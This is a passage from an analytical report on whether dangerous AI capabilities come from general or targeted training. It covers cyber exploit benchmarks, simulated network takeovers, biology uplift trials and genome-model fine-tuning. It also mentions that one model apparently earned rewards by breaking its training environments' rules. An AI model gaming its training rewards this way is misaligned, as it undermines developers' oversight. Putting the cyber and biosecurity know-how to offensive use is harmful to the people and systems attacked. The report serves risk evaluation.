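These results were by-products only in a narrow sense, because developers run much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI's statement about the May model rules out a system built for mathematics, like AlphaProof, but the model could still have trained on a great deal of mathematics. Most of the skill should probably count as a result of targeted training, although outsiders can't calculate the share.

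The companies also chose the problems. OpenAI found the disproof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that some of the team had already used AI on less prestigious ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the Navier–Stokes agents. When Anthropic calls its August result an "unintended byproduct", it means a by-product of the employee's request for a proof of the full hypothesis, not of how Claude learned mathematics.

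The 2026 results are therefore much better evidence that general models can outperform specialised systems than that models acquire skills without effort. They also show a general model doing work that previously had a specialised system. In 2024 Google DeepMind built a system specifically to write proofs in Lean. By September 2026 OpenAI could use GPT-6 Astra, one of its general models, to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours.

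### Biology, where specialists lead

Much of biology's most useful data isn't text. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and a model cannot learn to do that well by reading articles about proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews many specialised systems that followed. One, AlphaProteo, designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Across seven targets, its designs bound 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods.

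Evo 2 is a specialised system that resembles a general one. It learned from about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, the "letters" of genomes, taken from all domains of life, much as a language model learns from text. It can estimate the effects of mutations and write very long new sequences. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor Evo to design complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The researchers started from a known phage, and Chan and colleagues cite later work that found Evo 2's working designs stay close to known sequences.

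Skills that a model this broad learns in one part of its field carry over to others. Evo 2's developers knew this, so they left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned the model on data from 110 such viruses, and it acquired a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) report in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that an earlier genome model's developers also excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and that other scientists fine-tuned it on such viruses within weeks. That model was open, and fine-tuning takes far less computing than training from scratch.

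A narrow system can be dangerous without any spillover. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues took a drug-design model that normally avoids toxic molecules and changed it to favour them instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical agents as well as new ones, as Chan and colleagues recount. This was only a computer experiment, and making a weapon would take much more than a list of candidates. But the developers had deliberately trained the model to recognise toxicity because a drug company needs to avoid it, and the dangerous use relied on that same skill.

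General models are beginning to do tasks that specialised systems were built for. Chan and colleagues report that Claude has designed new protein binders that worked in laboratory tests. Language models can also operate specialised biology tools for people who don't know how to use them.

### Cost, data and control

A specialised system is usually the cheaper way to get one skill. If, for example, a general model costs $500 million to develop and a system for a single task costs $2 million, the general model is cheaper only when it replaces more than 250 of those systems. AI companies build general models because their customers have thousands of different tasks, and any by-product skills come at no extra development cost.

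The cheapest option now is often to specialise an existing general model. Ficek and colleagues used 128 graphics chips to fine-tune their larger model, though they used up to 760 for the contest. A general model can also be expensive to use on a hard task. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort, which used about 10,000 agents, in the millions of dollars. Claude's August result took only two sessions and 31 million output tokens.

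A specialised system needs data from its own domain, and the supply of that data often decides whether the system can be built. Contest programming has decades of past problems with tests attached. For AlphaProof, the data had to be created by translation. Pannu and colleagues identify a lack of high-quality data as a barrier to better biological models. A general model can make up for some missing data with what it has learned from other domains, but only if the skill depends on things that people write down.

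Specialised systems are easier to forecast than general models. Before the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the contest's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, so its success on that year's problem was not very surprising. Anthropic could not make such a forecast for Claude. In August 2026, it wrote that it did not expect the techniques behind Claude's partial result to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude and Alpöge had a proof by November, though it may not have come from those techniques.

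The two routes also differ in who can use the resulting skills. The builder of a specialised system can keep it private, as a government would with a weapon, while a company that sells a general model gives its customers access to most of the model's skills. Google DeepMind, for example, planned to offer its olympiad version of Gemini to mathematicians and other testers first and then to subscribers.

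But plenty of specialised systems are public too, especially in biology, where academics build many of them and share their work. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. The tools it classed as potentially dangerous were no harder to get than the others, and 61.5% of them were fully open source.

Outsiders can see a large general training run more easily than they can see its purpose, because tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide but the training data stays secret. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over what a model had been trained on. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize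 Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's statement that he asked OpenAI whether the new model had learned from those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. If Buckmaster can't find out whether his own files were used to train a model, a regulator has little chance of working out which skills the developer wanted it to learn.

The difficulty is reversed for a specialised project. A run on 128 chips would not stand out in a commercial data centre, but anyone who saw the data would know what the system was for.

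### "The LLM Mirage"

*The LLM Mirage*, by Gupta and Reddie (2026) of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, disputes the belief that AI's threat to national security grows with the amount of computing used to train the largest models. Small, specialised systems are central to its argument.

Gupta and Reddie think this belief took hold for understandable reasons. Scaling laws made computing power look like the best single predictor of what a model could do. Reports of abilities that appear suddenly in large models made it natural to fear crossing some threshold. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border, which suited existing export controls and led to legal thresholds based on computing power. Over time, they argue, officials began to treat computing power as if it were the danger, because they could measure it.

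This argument rests on two kinds of evidence. First, Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that American export rules allowed. Second, militaries get useful results from tiny systems. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading AI chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

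Gupta and Reddie would judge systems by their effects instead. They call an AI system weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it could immediately be used that way. A system that materially helps with either also counts. A model that monitors crops wouldn't count, because finding military targets with it would take substantial retraining.

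The evidence about chips is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek-R1 is a large general-purpose language model, not a task-specific system. Its existence shows that some chips get past export controls and that efficient methods can reduce the computing needed. It fits equally well with the view that dangerous skills come from general models and that more countries can build these models than US officials hoped.

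The evidence about small military systems is stronger but covers a narrow kind of task. Finding a radar in a photograph has a definite right answer, and a navy can collect thousands of labelled pictures. The Zhousidun dataset is also better evidence of what its makers wanted than of how well the resulting model works. Recognising a target is very different from the skills that worry AI developers most, such as finding an unknown flaw in unfamiliar software, which takes many steps that usually differ each time.

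The opposite view is that dangerous skills mostly appear first in large general models. Software security supports this view, since the most notable recent advance there came with Claude Mythos Preview, a general model and one of the strongest of its time. The mathematics research of 2026 also supports it, since nobody has built a small specialised system that can do comparable work. But evidence from biology and chemistry contradicts it. The drug-design model listed toxic molecules in 2022, before GPT-4 existed, and genome models designed working viruses. The evidence on persuasion is mixed, since a reward model made a small chatbot as persuasive as a much larger one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment.

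Whether a general or a specialised system does better depends on the task. Where a developer can define success in advance and collect examples of it, a specialised system is often enough and may well reach the capability first. Open-ended work that draws on many fields has so far favoured large general models. Gupta and Reddie's definition covers any system that can produce new exploits or design pathogens, whatever its developer intended, so it would include a commercial chatbot that acquired such a skill as a by-product.

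It also matters who is trying to do harm. All of Gupta and Reddie's examples of small systems involve militaries, which have engineers and can gather their own data. A criminal with neither would find it much easier to misuse an existing general model than to build a small system.

Skills can also move from large models into small ones. When Ficek and colleagues trained their small model with reinforcement learning alone, its one-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad rose only from 21.7% to 24.9%. Training on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's worked solutions raised it to 46.7%, slightly above the 45.5% scored by NVIDIA's own general model, which has 18 times as many active parameters. The small model was cheap and specialised, as Gupta and Reddie would predict, but it got most of its skill from a large general model. If hacking skills transfer the same way, a small hacking system could follow soon after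 a large model learns to hack well.

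## Software security: how much skill came without training for it

Companies rarely say which dangerous skills they have left out of a model's training, but Anthropic says it deliberately trained neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor its successor, Claude Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Comparing these two with Anthropic's Mythos models, the most capable at hacking that it has released, gives a rough measure of how much hacking skill comes from getting better at other things.

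### Why programmers and attackers need the same skills

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a customer's name and copies in whatever the customer types. A 100-byte name fills that space and overwrites the next 36 bytes, which belong to something else. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. An engineer can fix it with a one-line check, but first has to notice that the code never checks the name's length. An attacker has to notice the same thing to exploit it. A model rewarded for fixing bugs therefore gets a lot of practice at finding vulnerabilities, even if its developer never thinks about security.

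Exploit development starts once someone knows about the flaw. Most overlong names only crash the program, which gains the attacker very little. To take control, the attacker has to choose the extra bytes so that the program keeps running and does something its owner never intended. Browsers and operating systems make this difficult with defences such as loading programs at unpredictable places in memory and isolating the code that a web page runs. An attacker usually has to get past several of these defences in a row.

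Ordinary programming skill also helps with exploit development, because much of the work is reading unfamiliar code and working out why the last attempt failed. But exploit development overlaps less with commercial work than vulnerability discovery does, because few customers want a program to misbehave in a precise way.

An attacker needs both skills, and until recently most tests measured only the first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that earlier tests usually required a "proof of concept", which shows that someone can trigger a bug but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. The main tests now in use differ in where the model starts and what counts as success:

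| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as full success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of a past flaw, in 1,507 cases | Triggering that flaw |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 entry points into open-source programs, with no hints | Finding a flaw and using it to take control of the program |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the browser | Running unauthorised code that copies a secret |
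| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | Running any code the attacker likes |
| ExploitGym | Almost 900 known flaws in browsers, Linux and other software | Running unauthorised code and reading a secret |
| CyScenarioBench | A simulated organisation with staff and security monitoring | Completing a multi-stage operation |

OSS-Fuzz is the most useful of these benchmarks for separating skill at finding flaws from skill at exploiting them. It gives partial credit for causing a memory crash, which requires finding a flaw, and full credit only for taking control of the program. Anthropic developed the benchmark internally, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

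### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale, largely because of the model's security skills. The company instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these expert-level tasks before April 2025.

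Real attacks require many such steps in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

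Mythos Preview far outperformed other models on the new exploit tests. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic found that it could run arbitrary code using 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. No other model could do this with any of the flaws under the same conditions. With two hours per task on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

One of the model's ExploitBench solutions surprised the benchmark's creators. It worked almost every time, while the exploits already public for that flaw worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators, had discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

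Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 70.8% of 250 trials on the version of the Firefox test that Anthropic now reports. But almost every success relied on the same two bugs, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's document describing how it tested the model. The trials are therefore closer to repeated attempts at one problem than to 250 different problems. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two bugs. It could exploit four distinct bugs in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

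### How far ahead of the trend it was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a variant of the method behind its general capabilities index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is more certain than the size of that lead.

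Some people argued at the time that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says much of this disagreement arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5, and because several of the first comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The index mostly measures exploit development. Epoch AI found no public test of discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the leading models, so it instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These increases may overstate the advance in skill, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

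Epoch AI gives some evidence that they would have. The security company AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, received results from Mythos Preview that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found problems at a more advanced level than earlier AI tools.

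Mythos Preview probably made vulnerability discovery more practical by raising fewer false alarms. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves human reviewers a lot of time. The test results show a much clearer advance in exploit development than in discovery, although IAPS placed the model's largest reported advance in discovery.

### Three explanations for the jump

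According to a summary by Contrast Security, a software security company, Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview's security skills directly and that they followed from broader gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

AISI came to the same view after testing GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, about the same share as Mythos Preview. The fact that a second company reached that level so soon suggests that the first had no secret. But OpenAI had announced in February that it was training models to find vulnerabilities, so GPT-5.5 is poor evidence that the skill develops without training for it.

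Some outside researchers suspect that most of Mythos Preview's jump in cyber skill came from direct reinforcement learning on cyber tasks. They have no inside information, but their reasoning is plausible. Attacks are easy to check automatically, and there is a huge amount of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had the infrastructure for training coding agents, and its safety team had built cyber tests that it could have turned into training tasks. Its coding models were also good enough to succeed occasionally, which would have given reinforcement learning some successes to learn from.

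These researchers also point out that Mythos Preview's scores rose enormously in security, substantially in software engineering and less elsewhere. Improvements in pretraining usually raise scores more evenly. Mythos Preview was only modestly ahead of Opus 4.8 in general ability. It scored 158.3 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 155.5 for Opus 4.8, a lead only twice Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7. But Mythos Preview wrote working Firefox exploits in 70.8% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

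An uneven pattern may suggest cyber training, but it can also arise without any, because a test that counts only finished exploits makes small improvements in each step look larger than they are.

A third suggestion is that Mythos Preview got some of its practice by accident, because it sometimes broke the rules of its training environments and earned rewards for the results.

All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different results for a model that is good at programming and has had no deliberate cyber training. Such a model should hack nearly as well as Mythos if the skill is a by-product, and much worse if it came from direct training.

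### Claude Opus 5 as a test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026. The company wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, and that Opus 5 had still become much better at them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes its cyber skill to general improvements.

The natural comparison is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. (The same model with extra safeguards is on general sale as Claude Fable 5.) Anthropic ran these tests on all three models with the safeguards switched off. The last column shows how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 was covered by Opus 5:

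| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

For Firefox, for example, Opus 5 gained 43.6 percentage points on Opus 4.8, out of a gap of 79.6, which is 55%.

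The sources for the first row conflict on Opus 4.8's result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, but the company's earlier card for Opus 4.8 reports that it failed on 61.5%, and the Opus 5 card agrees with the earlier one. The conflict hardly matters here, because Opus 5 would have closed 97% of the gap even with the higher success rate for Opus 4.8.

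Opus 5 therefore reached Mythos 5's level at discovering flaws without targeted training, but not at exploiting them reliably. In the Firefox test, which gives half credit for partial control of the program, Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 172 of its 250 trials but turned only 13% of those into full exploits. Opus 5 got at least that far in 218 trials and produced full exploits in 60% of them, while Mythos 5 did so in 225 trials and produced full exploits in 98% of them.

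Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. If a Firefox exploit took ten equally difficult steps, the three models' success rates would correspond to getting each step right about 78%, 94% and 99% of the time. Opus 5 would then have closed 75% of the gap, compared with 55% when measured by overall success rate. ExploitBench allows a more direct check because it divides each exploit into 16 intermediate achievements. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80, so Opus 5 closed 87% of the gap in achievements and 75% of the gap in finished exploits. Finished exploits are the right measure of danger because an attacker needs one that works, but a score that counts partial progress is a fairer measure of what general training taught the model.

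The rise in scores from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is at least as informative as the remaining gap. If Opus 4.8's score is the baseline in the sum *baseline + spillover + targeted gain*, and the targeted gain is zero, as Anthropic states, then the whole rise is spillover. The rise was 41 percentage points on finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz and 44 points on exploiting flaws in Firefox. Nobody has published a larger spillover in a dangerous skill for a leading model with such a clear statement about its training.

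These results make it hard to believe that direct training explains all of this skill. Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, one of the hardest exploit tests, with an average of 10.14 achievements against 9.90. This was less than four months after Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Opus 5 was still behind on Firefox (52.4% against 70.8%) and on full OSS-Fuzz exploits (4 against 12).

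The results also indicate that something other than overall ability made Mythos 5 better at finishing exploits. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on several tests of office work, computer use and unfamiliar puzzles, so if general ability explained everything, the hacking scores would be nearly equal too.

### What could be wrong with the comparison

The difference between 79.4% and 80.0% on OSS-Fuzz is about five targets and could easily be due to chance. The difference between 4 and 13 full exploits is more convincing but not conclusive, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. The Firefox and ExploitBench differences rest on hundreds of trials each, though many trials repeat the same bugs.

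Mythos 5 may also be the larger model. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but it sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is cheaper to run. A larger model might be better at keeping a long chain of steps in order even if the two had identical training. Results on ExploitGym provide some support for this. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task but fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 could have pulled ahead because it handles long chains of steps better, or because it had learned more exploit techniques to try.

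The most serious gap is that Anthropic did not say, when it presented Mythos 5's cyber results, whether it had trained the model on cyber tasks. Contrast Security applies Anthropic's by-product explanation to the whole class of Mythos models, which would include Mythos 5. But Anthropic remarked that it avoided such training for the two Opus models, which would be odd if it avoided it for every model.

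What the remaining gap means depends on whether Mythos 5 had cyber training. If it did, the gap is an upper estimate of what that training added, since some of the difference may come from size. If it didn't, all of Mythos 5's skill is also a by-product, and the gap must have another cause. Opus 5's improvement counts as spillover in both cases, but the claim that reliable exploitation needs targeted training depends on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

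"Not trained on cyber tasks" also does not rule out that Opus 5 read about software security during training. Anthropic trained it on a broad mix of data that includes public text from the internet, and has not said that it removed security researchers' write-ups. The training data runs to May 2026, when the fixes for the Firefox and V8 flaws were already public, so some of the improvement on those tests could come from having read about the same bugs.

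The training mix also includes synthetic data that other models generated. Anthropic doesn't say which models, and Mythos Preview had been in use inside the company since February. If some of the data came from Mythos Preview, even data about ordinary programming, Opus 5 could have picked up part of its way of working. Ficek and colleagues' small programming model gained most of its skill from a larger model's written solutions. If Opus 5 learned from Mythos Preview in a similar way, some of what looks like spillover from Opus 5's training would have come from Mythos Preview, which is better at hacking.

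Comparing two small models, one trained on cyber tasks and one not, would settle most of these questions, but Anthropic has not published such an experiment.

### Why network attacks give a different answer

AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and concluded that it was about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings in full.

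Opus 5 took over the network The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, while Anthropic reports 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. Ten attempts each are too few to say which is better. A second network, Doing Life, is similar but has some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed all 23 steps of Doing Life. Opus 5 got the furthest, reaching step 22, one more than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average than they did.

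The third network, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not finish it when AISI first tested the model, but a later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model has finished it. On average, Opus 5 got further through it than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview.

These results fit the idea that general training teaches planning and persistence better than it teaches exploit writing. AISI fills its networks with familiar weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so the model rarely needs to invent a new way to take control of a well-protected program. It has to find a route through many machines, recover from mistakes and keep track of what it has learned, which is much like the work of any other long-running agent.

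However, Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap on CyScenarioBench, which also involves long operations. The security company Irregular built the benchmark with monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in alertness. Most of AISI's networks have nothing like this. Mythos 5 may have an advantage against active defenses, but Anthropic used only nine of the challenges, so a few unusual ones could also account for the difference. Scores depend heavily on which challenges are selected. In an earlier Anthropic announcement, listed by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 solved 36.7% and Opus 4.8 solved 16.6%, about ten and eight points lower than in the later comparison.

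For defenders, the AISI results may matter more than the exploit tests. Many organisations run the kind of outdated, badly configured systems that AISI simulates, and an attacker who gets inside one doesn't need an original exploit. If a model can take over such a network with only the skills it gained as a by-product of general training, then avoiding cyber training doesn't keep it harmless to the least protected organisations.

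### OpenAI's deliberate training

OpenAI has not published how many tasks it used to train GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities, what they looked like or how the model would have scored without them.

OpenAI's later results don't show an obvious advantage over models without deliberate cyber training. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger a flaw from a description, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, and Opus 4.8, which had no deliberate cyber training, scored 78.8%. Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, where Anthropic reports averages of 5.56 and 4.44 achievements out of 16.

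These results do not show that OpenAI's training achieved nothing. CyberGym is too easy to separate the leading models, and Epoch AI thinks about 5% of its descriptions are too vague for a model to identify the right flaw. OpenAI also said it had trained for finding flaws, while ExploitBench measures exploiting them. Anthropic ran every model with the same standard software, which may have suited Claude better than GPT. Still, Claude did better than GPT on ExploitBench, although OpenAI was the company that reported security training for its general models.

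A model's name, like its score, is a poor guide to how it was trained. OpenAI also offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 81.9% on CyberGym, 0.1 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5. SoftwareReviews describes the versions as having different thresholds for refusing a request. Customers who qualify for GPT-5.5-Cyber apparently get a model that refuses fewer requests but has almost the same skill.

That skill has also spread to OpenAI's everyday models. *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes the first Instant model that OpenAI treats as "High" in cybersecurity. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the label is a precaution and doesn't show how much of the skill came from targeted training.

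### What Claude Mythos 5.1 adds

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, and its results cast some doubt on the most striking number in the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 shows that the new model became much better at exploiting flaws but no better at finding them:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 76.7% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
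| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 12 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147, trials with a full exploit | 70.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Four models with very different exploit skills each found flaws in 77% to 80% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. The most likely reason is that the test has a practical ceiling near 80%, because the remaining targets are extremely hard or otherwise unsuitable. If so, Mythos 5 could be considerably better than Opus 5 at finding flaws without scoring much higher. The claim that Opus 5 closed 99% of the gap holds only for flaws about as difficult as those in OSS-Fuzz.

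General training more than doubled the success rate at discovery, from 38.5% to 79.4%. A ceiling on the test's scores means that the true improvement was, if anything, larger. It also means that nobody yet knows whether targeted training helps a model find the hardest flaws, such as those in software that experts have searched for years.

The newer results make the gap in exploitation look wider. Mythos 5.1 produced 222 full exploits in 410 ExploitBench runs, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and 99 for Opus 5. Opus 5 closed only 44% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 on that test, and 49% on Firefox. Anthropic released Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks apart. Mythos 5.1 is also better than Mythos 5 at most other things, so its improvement could reflect further cyber training or further general progress.

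Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, which covers models that give attackers meaningful help but still need people to run a large operation. The upper tier is for models that can run a large operation alone and develop new methods of attack as they go. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to the upper tier, but it has not yet seen the model develop a new kind of attack.

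## Biology and chemistry: from textbook knowledge to laboratory help

A model can attack a test server hundreds of times in an afternoon, and a program can check every attempt. Models have no comparable way to practice growing cells or making a compound. Making a biological or chemical weapon requires physical work in a laboratory, so general training can supply only part of the skill.

A model's knowledge of biology and chemistry comes from the biomedical papers and other scientific text in its pretraining data, but much of its reasoning ability comes from training on other subjects. Finding out why an experiment failed is similar to debugging a program, since both involve listing possible causes and testing the most likely ones first.

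Reinforcement learning on laboratory work itself is much harder, because a thousand week-long experiments, done one after another, would take about 19 years. Laboratory work also relies on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

But biologists do some of their work on a computer, such as analysing data, designing DNA sequences and programming laboratory robots. Software can check much of this work, so general training should help most with it.

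### Tests of laboratory troubleshooting

In 2025 Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can help troubleshoot virology experiments. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions require images.

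Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker earns credit only for selecting all the true ones and no false ones. For the human baseline, virologists answered questions they hadn't seen before in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

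The virologists scored 22.1% on average, while the best model of the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. The experts' low score reflects the strict marking as well as the difficulty. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, the scores would correspond to these rates of judging a single statement correctly:

| Test-taker | VCT score | Implied accuracy per statement |
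|---|---|---|
| Virologists in their own specialities | 22.1% | 78% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 58% | 91% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | about 61% | 92% |

The 2026 scores come from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off and excluded questions the model refused. The model scored about the same on a newer version of the VCT that makes it harder to guess answers from the wording, so such guessing probably doesn't explain much of its score.

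Justen (2025), in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, compared 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found a similar pattern beyond virology. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled between late 2022 and April 2025, and several models matched or beat experts on other difficult tests, including one on planning DNA assembly. Models that could reason at length before answering usually did better. Developers train that kind of reasoning largely on mathematics and programming, so these models' higher scores are some evidence that it transfers to biology.

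Progress has since become less even. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on the VCT and on a similar test about human pathogens, but worse on a test of molecular biology and on one of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found no clear jump in the newer model's biological capabilities. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, concluded that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative about the leading models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real risks.

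Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a model can help a beginner in the laboratory. An expert wrote each question, chose the relevant details and described the problem in the right technical terms, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter.

### Novices working at a computer

Uplift trials test how well people perform tasks with a model's help, and the early ones found little benefit. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over internet access on written tasks about biological threats, too small to distinguish from chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

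Zhang and colleagues ran a newer trial in 2025 and found a large effect. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task on the computer, with or without AI. The trial used eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

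Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This overall figure seems high because the largest improvement on any individual test was about fourfold, so "severalfold" is a safer description of the effect. Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, because participants sometimes overruled good answers or failed to get them from the models. This suggests that the trial underestimated what a skilled user could achieve, but it also shows how much the tasks suited the models. When a model can already answer a test's questions, a person who copies its answers will show a large uplift without having learned much biology.

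Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the models' safeguards. They used commercial models from the first half of 2025, before several of today's safeguards existed.

### Novices in a laboratory

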